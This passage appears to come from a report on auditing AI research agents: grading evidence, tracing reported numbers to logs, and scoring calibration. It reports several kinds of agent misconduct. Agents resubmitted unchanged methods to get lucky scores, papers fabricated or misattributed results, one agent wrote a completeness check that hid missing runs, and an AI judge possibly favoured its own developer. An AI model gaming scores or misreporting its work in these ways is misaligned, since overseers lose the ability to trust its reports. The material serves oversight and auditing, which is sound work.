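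The review grades confidence in eight main findings as moderate for one, low for three and very low for four. The finding graded moderate is a descriptive one, that most systems choose particular experts, models or agents instead of blending several. Every claim that one family of methods does better than another is graded low or very low.

One of the very low ratings is a good example of inconsistency. Across 20 families of methods, the more often papers on a family reported better quality, the less often they reported savings in computation, with a correlation of -0.54. Among papers from named journals and conferences, the correlation was only -0.13. Mai and colleagues concluded that the apparent trade-off came largely from what each research community chose to compare its methods with.

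The paper gives conflicting accounts of where the ratings start. According to the methods section, comparative claims start at low, but according to the caption to the table of ratings, everything starts at high. One comparison is rated low despite concerns about both bias and indirectness, which is possible only if it started at high. To prevent this confusion, a report should list the starting level and every deduction beside the final grade.

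### The honesty example, graded

Two of the five claims in the invented honesty report show how the grading works. The rerun claim is that lying will fall by at least 5 points on average in new training runs of the same model. The deployment claim is that lies in real conversations will fall by at least a fifth.

| Step | Rerun claim | Deployment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Start: trained model compared with the same model untrained | High | High |
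| Risk of bias: the method was the best of 40 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Imprecision: one training run | Low | Low |
| Indirectness: one small model and two benchmarks stand in for real use | No change | Two levels, to very low |

The rerun claim is about new training runs, and the agent has done only one. A grader who treated prompts as patients would still find no imprecision, because the 95% interval for the drop on benchmark A runs from 6 to 18 points, all above the 5-point threshold, and the agent used more prompts than it needed. It used 500 before training and 500 after, and about 360 each time would be enough to detect a fall from 40% to 30%.

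The deductions for the deployment claim add up to four levels, but the claim can drop only three before it reaches the lowest grade, very low. A second training run would still leave it at very low, so the grade has to be reported with all the reasons for it. Someone who saw only the grade might pay for more runs and not understand why it stayed the same.

A finished statement puts the probability in one sentence and the evidence grade in another. It then gives the reasons for both, the cheapest test that would change them, and the next stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support. For the rerun claim, the agent could write:

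> If we trained the same 2-billion-parameter model five more times, lying on new benchmark A prompts would very likely (85%) fall by at least 5 points on average. We lowered the evidence grade for this claim from high to low, one level because this method was the best of 40 we tried and one level because we trained the model only once. We still give 85% because the measured drop was 12 points and similar methods have usually worked. One more training run, scored on new prompts, would take a day. A good result would raise the probability to about 95%, and a bad one would lower it to about 60%. Either result would raise the grade to moderate. We do not claim that the method works on other benchmarks.

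The grade rises even after a bad result because it measures how strong the evidence is, whether that evidence supports the finding or contradicts it. The new run would not have been chosen for its good result, so the first deduction would no longer apply.

The statement leaves out GRADE's standard wording for low certainty because "may reduce lying" would contradict "very likely" in the previous sentence. Writers should therefore give the evidence grade only as a level, such as "low", and choose the verb to match the probability.

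The deployment claim needs a shorter statement:

> We give a 30% chance that a model trained with this method will tell at least a fifth fewer lies in 10,000 real conversations than the same model without it. The evidence grade for this claim is very low. We started at high and lowered the grade for selection and for the single training run, as above, and by two more levels because we tested one small model on two benchmarks and never in real use. The result on benchmark B was unclear. Tests on five other benchmarks, named in advance, would change the probability most per dollar, but only a trial with real conversations could raise the grade above low. We do not claim that the model is honest where reviewers cannot detect a lie.

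The 30% is a guess based on little evidence, and it will probably change a lot after the first good test. It is still useful, because a developer who would deploy the method only if it had at least a 70% chance of success can see that it isn't ready.

### Anthropic's automated researchers, graded

The study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic released in August 2026, is a harder test because it is real and fairly careful. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

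A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed:

share closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean multiplies the numbers together before taking a root, so a single benchmark without improvement made the overall score zero.

The design removes several common reasons for lowering a grade. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method and why it should work. The system froze the text before there were any results, so the agent could not adjust its reasoning to fit them. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and its data was stored in a user account the agents could not read.

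On all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues also used one leading method per failure to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gain persisted. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure.

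The held-out benchmarks were public and the agents could search the web, so an agent could have trained on a copy without knowing it was the hidden test. A monitor checked the code for benchmark data, but it was also Claude Opus 4.8 and might have missed what the agents missed. Core GRADE advises comparing doubtful evidence with cleaner evidence. The improvement also appeared on Petri, where the scenarios were new and leaked questions could hardly have helped. This is a good reason not to lower the grade.

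Cheating also weakens this claim less than it first appears to. A second check after the runs flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result. A lucky score on the visible benchmarks also would not carry over to the held-out one.

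#### The comparison with people

The claim that agents beat human researchers has much weaker support. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven failures that people worked on, the agents' best method outscored the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

The agents could test and revise their ideas for up to two days, but the people could not do so at all. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which Chen and colleagues say biases it upwards. They do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

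Their own audits suggest that differences in rank near the top of the leaderboard meant little. On deception, Petri's judge gave the winning method 5.7 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4. On prompt injection, the winner did slightly better, at 2.1 against 2.5. They audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so the results are only a reason for caution about methods picked because they won.

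Anthropic's announcement also makes the difference look larger than it was. It compares the agents' 85% of the deception gap with 20% for human researchers. The 85% is an average of the agents' final results over several searches, while the 20% is an average over good and bad proposals from six people. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

#### What happened to capability

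The paper's appendix does not support the claim in Anthropic's announcement that the agents' fixes for all ten failures came "without degrading capabilities". A method failed the capability check only if the 95% interval for its score lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points to fail.

Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to rule out chance, but if the training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. Chance is still a poor explanation for the ten drops even though the results are not fully independent, since they share the same 200 prompts and some share a base model.

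The wording has improved since August, in ways a grader should ask for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in the results section of the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the reported method "preserves general capability". The later version changes this to "largely preserves", and its title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized".

#### The grades

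The last claim in the table below draws on a separate experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. The best set closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was not an independent test.

The probabilities are a judgement, and another grader could reasonably choose different ones.

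| Claim | Probability | Evidence grade | Deductions from high |
|---|---|---|---|
| If someone retrains the same small models, the top methods beat the untrained models on the held-out benchmark for at least nine of the ten failures | 90% | High | None |
| On a much larger test of following instructions, the reported methods lower scores by at least 3 points on average | 90% | Moderate | Imprecision, one level |
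| On at least four of the seven failures, agents beat experienced researchers who can also test and revise their ideas for eight hours | 60% | Very low | Selection, one level; people could not revise, two levels |
| In real use, a frontier model trained by such agents shows at least a fifth less of the ten failures than the same model before that training | 70% | Very low | The agent optimised the test score, one level; audits in place of real use, two levels |

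The first grade is high only because the claim is narrow. It covers any improvement, however small, on failures and models that Chen and colleagues chose because there was plenty of room to improve. A claim about new failures would need a deduction for imprecision, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. The held-out benchmarks also had to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, so a model could pass and still lie when instructed to.

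The second and fourth claims have fairly similar probabilities but very different grades. A developer could rely on the second when planning what to fix, but should test the fourth in a trial, because one good study of real use could move its probability almost anywhere.

Chen and colleagues' limitations section is candid, but it is not enough to produce these grades. Besides the reliance on proxies and the lack of extensive further training, it mentions that the capability tests cover only maths, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and that the 28 people may not represent the strongest researchers. Nearly all of these limitations are forms of indirectness. A grader also has to read the results section, which contains the warning about the best of 150 methods, and an appendix, which reports the falls in instruction-following.

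### Who should assign the grade

The agent that ran an experiment has the fullest record of it, but it is also the rater most likely to be generous, because developers train agents partly on human approval. Some evidence suggests that language models are bad at this kind of grading even when the work is someone else's.

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to rate the evidence behind medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Without examples, six gave no usable answers because they either kept repeating one grade or ignored the format. The typical accuracy of the rest was 22%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Showing the models eight graded examples did not help.

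He also trained a simple statistical readout to predict the grade from each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The readout's typical accuracy was 47%. Always answering "low" would have scored 49%, because that share of the test claims was graded low. Rank correlation with the true grades, a more informative measure here, was 0.34 for the readout and about zero for the grades the models stated, so the activations contained some information that the stated grades did not.

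Most of that information came from the typical wording of weakly supported claims. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical readout scored 72, but a program that looked only at words and strings of letters scored 79. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout on two medical grading systems and tested it on a third, its score fell to 52.

The result may not apply directly to automated researchers. The largest models had 70 billion parameters, and the study included none of the closed models that lead the field. Each model saw only a one-sentence claim, without the studies behind it, so it had to recall or guess the evidence instead of assessing it. The answers used for grading are also questionable. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh sorted into moderate, low and very low by their relative scores for risk of bias. None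 of these trials could be rated "high", so a model that gave an excellent trial that rating was marked wrong.

The study is a reason to test an AI grader before trusting it, and its finding about wording suggests how. An auditor can write up one experiment twice with the same facts, once in cautious language and once in confident language. If the grades differ, the grader is responding to style. The auditor can then keep the language fixed and change a fact, such as reducing the number of training runs from five to one. The grade should fall if the grader is responding to the evidence rather than the style.

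The work can be divided so that no rater has to be trusted with all of it. The agent that ran the experiment states its probability, which auditors can later score, and records the facts the grade depends on: the number of runs, the number of methods it tried, the models and the tests. A rater that took no part in the experiment checks those facts against the log and decides on each of the five reasons before seeing any proposed grade. If this rater is an AI model, it should come from a different developer, because Bowkis and colleagues' concern about shared errors applies to graders as much as to researchers.

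People cannot grade everything that agents produce. Mai and colleagues could not check all 2,184 of their comparisons by hand, so they checked a sample of 60 bias judgements and found that 93% followed the tool's rules. That rate measures how consistently a rater applies the rules, but not whether the rules are right. A developer could have people check a random sample of grades in the same way, and grade in full any claim that a decision to deploy a model depends on.

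## Tracing reported numbers to the work that produced them

An evidence grade describes the experiment behind a claim, so it is worthless if the number in the claim came from a different experiment. In the invented honesty report, lying on benchmark A fell from 40% to 28%. Suppose the 28% belongs to another method's run, and the log for this method shows 38%. The drop is then only 2 points, with a 95% interval from about -4 to 8, and almost nothing supports the claim that a rerun would show a 5-point fall. Raters applying GRADE's criteria would miss the mistake, because they assume that the results were copied correctly. They therefore have to check where a number came from before they grade the evidence for it.

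### The procedure

1. Keep the record. For every run, the agent saves the code version, settings, random seed, logs and raw outputs, including each answer the model gave and how the scorer marked it. Failed runs stay in the record too, since they help an auditor detect selective reporting. The agent should be able to add files to this record but not change them.
2. Link each number to its source. The agent names the run, the metric, the data split (such as training or test data) and the calculation.
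3. Recompute the number. A program outside the agent's control repeats the calculation from the raw outputs and checks that the result rounds to the printed figure.
4. Send whatever the program cannot trace to a person.

Suppose the honesty report's record is complete for benchmark A but has two faults for benchmark B.

| Reported lying rate | Source | Recomputed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on A, before training | Untrained model, 500 test prompts | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | Matches |
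| 28% on A, after training | Run 17, 500 other test prompts | 140 ÷ 500 = 28% | Matches |
| 35% on B, before training | Untrained model, 300 test prompts | No saved answers | Cannot check |
| 32% on B, after training | Run 17, 300 other test prompts | 102 ÷ 300 = 34% | Conflicts |

The grader can grade the claims that depend only on benchmark A. For benchmark B, a person has to find out where the 32% came from, and the agent has to test the untrained model again. Until then, the claim about other benchmarks should stay ungraded.

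The first step matters most because the others depend on it. Ding and colleagues point out that without seeds and execution traces, nobody can independently rerun the work, even in principle.

### An integrity check on 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested how well agents' papers match their records. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, helped set 15 open research problems, each an unpublished follow-up to an existing paper. Nine agents attempted all 15 and submitted 135 papers with code and logs. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked each submission against a list of integrity conditions, such as whether the paper's numbers trace to its logs, and only 21 submissions passed.

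A submission failed if it missed a single condition, but this strictness explains little of the result. If the pass mark had been 90% of the conditions, 31 submissions would have passed, and six of the nine agents would still have had no passing submissions.

The judge found that 90 papers did not match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded numbers, typed directly into the program, as if the program had computed them.

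In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate, even though the instructions had listed them. A developer who wants complete records should have software save them automatically instead of asking the agent to do it.

Agents' own checks are a poor substitute for an auditor's. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the script that launched the runs. It then built a completeness check from the script's list instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews. An auditor should therefore compare the record of runs with the original plan.

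Lee and colleagues report that MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of machine-learning research, had already found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. The two benchmarks used different agents, tasks and definitions, so comparing their failure rates would not show whether agents have become more honest.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed integrity check doesn't show whether the agent invented a number or copied the wrong one. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims by hand from 18 of the same submissions. After excluding 45 that were settings or extraction errors, it traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as some other quantity, and 6 had no source in the files. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, the paper estimates that about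 four in five unsupported numbers exist in the agent's files but belong to another experiment, metric or run.

One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Others reported the baseline's score as the new method's, or one run's result as the average of three. A simple way to prevent copying errors like these is to have software insert each number from the results file, so that the agent never types it.

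Misattribution is clearly common in this benchmark, but the four-in-five figure can't show that invention is rare, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that a made-up value will usually match one of them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered real values, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. Most invented numbers could therefore have ended up in the "wrong source" group. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57, and the only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which looks like a coincidence. The swapped standard deviation is much harder to explain by chance.

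### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for each reported number, accepted 87–95% of the numbers that the annotators had found unsupported. Misattributed numbers pass this test because they are, by definition, in the files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the context of each number. It collects the words around the number in the paper, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then finds every stored result that rounds to the same value and compares those words with the result's label and file name:

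score = shared words / √(words around the number × distinct words in both sets combined)

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain. The checker found 0.87487 in a results file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and this match scored 0.38, above the required 0.12. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

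A number can still score high by chance when a file holds many similar results with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the reported number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

The annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified claims traceable, a precision of 92%. The result held on submissions the team had set aside until the rules were final, where 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable. Protection against misattribution comes mainly from comparing context, which reaches the same precision without decoys. The decoys protect against invented numbers. The checker certified 1.3% of a separate set of deliberately wrong values, and would have certified 19% without the decoys.

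The annotators were on the research team but labelled the claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 45 of the 48 claims that two of them labelled.

### What "not verified" means

The checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper. Of the 126 labelled results it did not certify, the annotators traced 80 to the right source, so treating "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong for nearly two-thirds of them.

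The checker sometimes misses good numbers. When a sentence reports several results, the words describing the other results lower each number's score. In a dense table of similar results, a decoy may match as well as the real value. Sometimes the stored result's label is too generic to identify it. Agents can reduce these failures by giving every saved result a descriptive label.

A rerun can also fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system that tried to reproduce an image-quality score of 32.24 and got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so the system could run only part of the experiment. It recorded the claim as "blocked" instead of "mismatched". Audit reports should keep those outcomes separate, because a mismatched claim needs a correction, while a blocked one can't be checked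 until someone supplies the missing file.

A language model can help with the remaining numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same excerpts that the annotators saw. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The model and the checker were right about 51 of the 52 numbers they both accepted. A sensible arrangement is for the checker to certify the numbers it can, the model to sort the rest by how suspicious they look, and a person to decide.

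The papers checked contained an average of 147 numerical claims each, so 23% coverage would still leave the reviewer with more than 110 per paper. The reviewer should start with the numbers that the graded claims depend on.

### When AI judges disagree

The figure of 21 passes out of 135 depends on the judge. GPT-6 Astra, which did the judging, was also one of the nine agents being judged, and its submissions passed more often than any other agent's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions under the same instructions and conditions. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

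They attribute the disagreements to differences in judgement rather than random variation, because each judge was consistent when it regraded a submission. But Claude had regraded only four of the 30 submissions. In a larger test by Lee and colleagues, each judge graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of them, and Claude did so for only 69%. Some of the eight disagreements could therefore be due to chance, although chance alone would not usually split them seven to one.

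Another possibility is that Claude favoured agents built by Anthropic, its own developer. It was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every group of agents, and the gap was largest for Anthropic's. With 30 submissions, this pattern could easily be luck. The judges still ranked the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents first, then Anthropic's, then those with openly available weights.

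Humans didn't settle the disputed verdicts, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra's grading with scientists' opinions, but they asked the scientists about each paper's success, weaknesses and quality, not whether its numbers matched the logs. Any report that quotes an integrity pass rate should name the judge, and nobody should compare pass rates from different judges.

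An AI judge may also check too few numbers. On average, GPT-6 Astra gave papers by Claude Opus 5.5 slightly higher integrity scores than papers by GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the context checker certified only 14% of the numbers in the Claude papers, compared with 63% in the Sol papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge may have checked mainly headline results, because it had only two or three conditions about traceability per paper. They had too few labelled claims from the Claude papers to test this hypothesis.

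### Recomputing instead of searching

The context checker has to guess which stored result a sentence refers to. Three other systems avoid the guess by following the calculation itself.

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) has the agent write a "recipe" for each reported number, a few lines of code that compute it from the raw data. A separate program runs the recipe whenever the agent edits the paper, and the result must round to the printed number. The recipe must read data files that haven't changed since the session began, and it can't contain the printed number itself.

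In a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers, two AI auditors agreed on 13 errors. Rerunning the recipes caught 12 of them, while a search for stored values caught one. Rerunning the recipes also wrongly flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers, and the search wrongly flagged 22. People then recomputed 122 of the 300 numbers by hand and found 16 errors, 14 of which had been caught by rerunning the recipes. The other two were missed because their recipes computed a slightly different quantity from the one in the text. For example, one recipe counted 14 data series when only 12 were distinct.

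Nguyen and Bagci also tested when the check should run. They planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise the papers. Without the check, an average of 3.1 errors per paper remained. When the agent could run the check but didn't have to, 3.0 remained. When the check ran automatically after each edit, none remained, even when the agent had instructions to keep the paper's headline results as favourable as before. These were good conditions for the method, because every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe.

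*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (not the Chen who led the Anthropic study), audits finished papers by giving a coding agent the paper and its code. The agent lists every numerical result and figure label, reads the code for contradictions, and runs experiments to check claims it can't settle by reading. It then gives each claim one of six verdicts: verified, fabricated data, fabricated experiment, fabricated result, no code, or insufficient evidence.

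FabScore checked 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. It verified 50.0%, classified 21.2% as fabricated and could not resolve 28.8%. "Fabricated" covers any mismatch between the paper and the code or results, including programming mistakes, so it doesn't imply intent to deceive. The fabrication rate ranged from 0.4% of claims for FARS, a 2026 research system, to 53.6% for an agent from the MLR-Bench project.

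People checked FabScore's 144 fabrication verdicts for 30 of the papers and confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%. They did not look for fabrications that FabScore had missed, but there were probably many. This version of FabScore used Claude Code as its coding agent. A version that used OpenAI's Codex raised more false alarms on the same papers but also found 270 fabrications that people confirmed. If the two versions divided the papers into similar claims, the Claude Code version missed nearly half of the fabrications it could have found, and the true rate is higher than 21.2%.

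Reviewers who see only the paper miss much more. FabScore found fabrications in submissions to a conference for AI-written papers, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about just 14% of them. The reviewers mostly noticed contradictions within the text, but a mismatch between the paper and its code usually doesn't create one. Even an error that a reviewer notices may not affect the verdict. When Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong numbers in a paper, more than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

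Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony published **data-to-paper**, an older system, in December 2024. It guides language models from a dataset to a finished paper and tracks information between the steps. Each number in the paper links back to a table, then to the output file behind the table, and then to the lines of code that produced the file, so a reader can trace the number without searching the whole project. The team added the links after testing the system's accuracy, so there is no measurement of how many errors the links help readers catch.

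| System | When the check happens | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperAnchor | At every edit | Caught 14 of 16 errors that people found | A recipe can compute the wrong quantity |
| FabScore | After the paper is finished | People confirmed 142 of 144 fabrication verdicts | Probably misses many mismatches |
| data-to-paper | Links added during writing, for a person to follow | No test of the links | Depends on a person following them |

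PaperAnchor and FabScore suit different stages of an audit. An automated researcher should run recipes while it writes, because wrong numbers are easiest to fix then. Before anyone relies on an important claim, an auditor should also have a second agent read and run the code. A recipe takes the data files as given, so if the experiment's code wrote a made-up score into them, the recipe would reproduce it.

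### Traceable numbers from unsound experiments

Ifargan and colleagues checked ten papers that data-to-paper had written about two simple datasets without human help. Every table correctly showed the results of the analysis, but two of the papers had major mistakes. One drew conclusions that went beyond its data, and the other used a faulty analysis to claim a link between politicians' parties and their interactions on Twitter.

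Shen and colleagues found the same problem in code written by AI agents. Of 96 projects they could audit, 33 reproduced their reported numbers. In eight of those 33, the code did not match the claims in the report, but an auditor who only reran the experiments would have passed them.

Code that matches the report can still measure the wrong thing. In the honesty example, the 28% traces exactly to 140 answers that the benchmark's scorer marked as lies, but tracing cannot show whether the scorer marked them correctly.

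## Scoring an agent's stated probabilities

In the honesty report, the agent gives an 85% chance that lying will fall by at least 5 points on average over five new training runs. One outcome can't show whether the agent is well calibrated, so an auditor needs many of its probabilities and a fair way to find out which claims were true.

### The procedure

1. Collect the probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, in a log that the agent can't edit later.
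2. Fix how each claim will be settled: the test, the threshold, the deadline, and what happens if the test can't be run.
3. Draw claims at random from everything the agent has claimed, separately for each kind of claim.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the probabilities settle them.
5. Score the probabilities against the outcomes.

A claim that has been through step 4 is a resolved claim.

*Blind Spots* (2026) tests small models on command-line tasks. Each model sees only the task's instructions and gives its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1. The model answers five times, and the paper averages the answers to reduce random variation.

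Auditors should score the probability printed in the report, because readers use that one. Estimates made partway through the work can be much less accurate. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents halfway through long tasks estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but succeeded 31% of the time. Their final estimates were better calibrated, though still too high.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and state its chance of resolving each one. Eight had already been solved before the model gave its probabilities, two of them by the model itself. Another five were badly worded. One of these allowed a constant to be zero, which made the equation trivial, and the model's solution relied on that flaw. Removing all 13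 conjectures changed the result from 13 solved out of 100 to 9 out of 87. The team reports both counts, and auditors should do the same, because dropping claims after the outcomes are known is an easy way to improve a record.

Random sampling matters because an agent would offer its safest claims for testing, and an auditor on a budget would pick the cheapest ones.

### Where the truth comes from

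| Source of truth | What it settles well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns with new seeds | Whether a result recurs | Repeats any mistake in the code or scorer |
| Independent replication | Whether the described method works | A failure may be the replicator's fault |
| Planted answers | Whether the agent finds something the auditor put there | Planted cases may not resemble real ones |
| Finished but unpublished research | Open questions with answers that the agent can't look up | Scarce, expensive and soon out of date |

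Reruns are easy, but random variation makes a single rerun an unreliable check on a prediction. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models choose experiments, reran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds to measure the unavoidable prediction error. This error was at least a fifth of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Suppose the honesty method's true effect is a 6-point drop, and runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Five new runs would then average a drop of 5 points or more only about 71% of the time. An agent certain that the true effect is 6 points should still state a probability of 71%, because the claim is about the average of those five runs.

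In an independent replication, a second researcher or agent writes new code from the description of the method. This can work well when the description is precise. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two models separately implement the same 66 ideas. The two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation for 58 ideas, including 25 for which they were identical. The large differences came from ideas that left choices open and from faulty implementations, such as one in which the model set its own time limit and stopped before training finished.

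To plant an answer, an auditor might train a model to lie about one topic and ask the agent whether the model lies, and about what. The truth is then certain and available at once. (Planting an experiment with no effect also tests for overclaiming.)

Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers so that their agents could not find the answers online. Such material is expensive. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time on 405 questions about recently published experiments, and models trained later may have read the papers reporting them. An auditor who uses research papers should score the agent against the papers' findings, not reviewers' verdicts, because reviewers can disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials at a leading AI conference in which separate committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of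 the accept-or-reject decisions.

A reasonable plan is to settle most of the sample with reruns and independently replicate a random subset. The replications would show how often a rerun confirms a wrong result by repeating the original mistake.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

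Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The error scores quoted earlier for Canadian analysts and NATO officials are Brier scores.

If we group the claims by stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that were true. Despite the name, lower is better.
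- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the share for all claims together. Higher is better, because it means the agent's probabilities separate likely claims from unlikely ones.
- Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims multiplied by the share of false ones. It depends on the claims and not on the agent.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor determines whether each of an agent's 100 claims is true. The agent had assigned a probability of 90% to 40 of them, 70% to another 40, and 50% to the remaining 20.

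| Stated probability | Claims | True | Share true | Part of reliability | Part of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.0160 | 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0010 |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0010 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005 | 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0020 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 65% | 0.0175 | 0.0030 |

Uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so the Brier score is 0.0175 − 0.0030 + 0.2275 = 0.242.

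This score is worse than the 0.2275 the agent would have received by answering 65% every time. Nobody could have known in advance that 65% was the best constant, but any constant from about 53% to 77% would have beaten the agent. The agent did worse because its reliability penalty, which came almost entirely from the 90% claims, exceeded its resolution, which was low because its probabilities did little to separate true claims from false ones.

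### Why a proper score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if agents get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose an agent believes a claim has probability *p* but states *q*. Its expected Brier score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent states, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. An agent that believes a claim is 70% likely to be true expects a score of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.25 if it states 90%.

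Many natural scoring rules don't give an agent its best expected score for stating what it believes. If an auditor averaged the absolute differences between stated probabilities and outcomes, without squaring them, an agent that is 70% confident would expect an average error of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would score better by exaggerating.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the average of −ln(the probability the agent gave to what happened), and again lower is better. It penalizes near-certainty in false claims much more heavily than the Brier score does. When a claim is false, raising its stated probability from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the Brier penalty, from 0.98 to 0.998, but raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. If the agent states a false claim at 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

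The choice of scoring rule can change whether an agent appears to do better than always answering 50%. In the invented case, the agent's logarithmic score is 0.706, worse than the 0.693 it would get by always answering 50%, but its Brier score is slightly better than that baseline's. The difference comes from the 12 false claims that the agent rated at 90%.

The Brier score is a better default than the logarithmic score because its parts are easy to compute and no single claim can dominate it. For claims about rare disasters, developers need to distinguish 99% from 99.9%, so auditors should use the logarithmic score and forbid answers of exactly 0% or 100%.

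Either score rewards honest probabilities only if the agent is trying to improve its average score. If a developer tests twenty agents and keeps the one with the best score, an agent can improve its chance of winning by stating probabilities more extreme than it believes.

### How many claims it takes

The invented agent was right on 28 of the 40 claims that it rated at 90%. The 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 53% to 83%, which excludes 90%. A well-calibrated agent would do this badly less than once in 2,000 tries, so the agent is overconfident, but it is much less certain by how much.

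The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The intervals for the 70% group (about 48–79%) and the 50% group (about 32–77%) include the stated probabilities. Even if claims in all three groups were equally likely to be true, chance would produce an average resolution of about 0.0046, which is more than the 0.0030 in the table. The auditor therefore has no evidence that this agent can tell its better claims from its worse ones. Chance also inflates the reliability penalty, but a perfectly calibrated agent would average a penalty of only about 0.0055, well below this agent's 0.0175.

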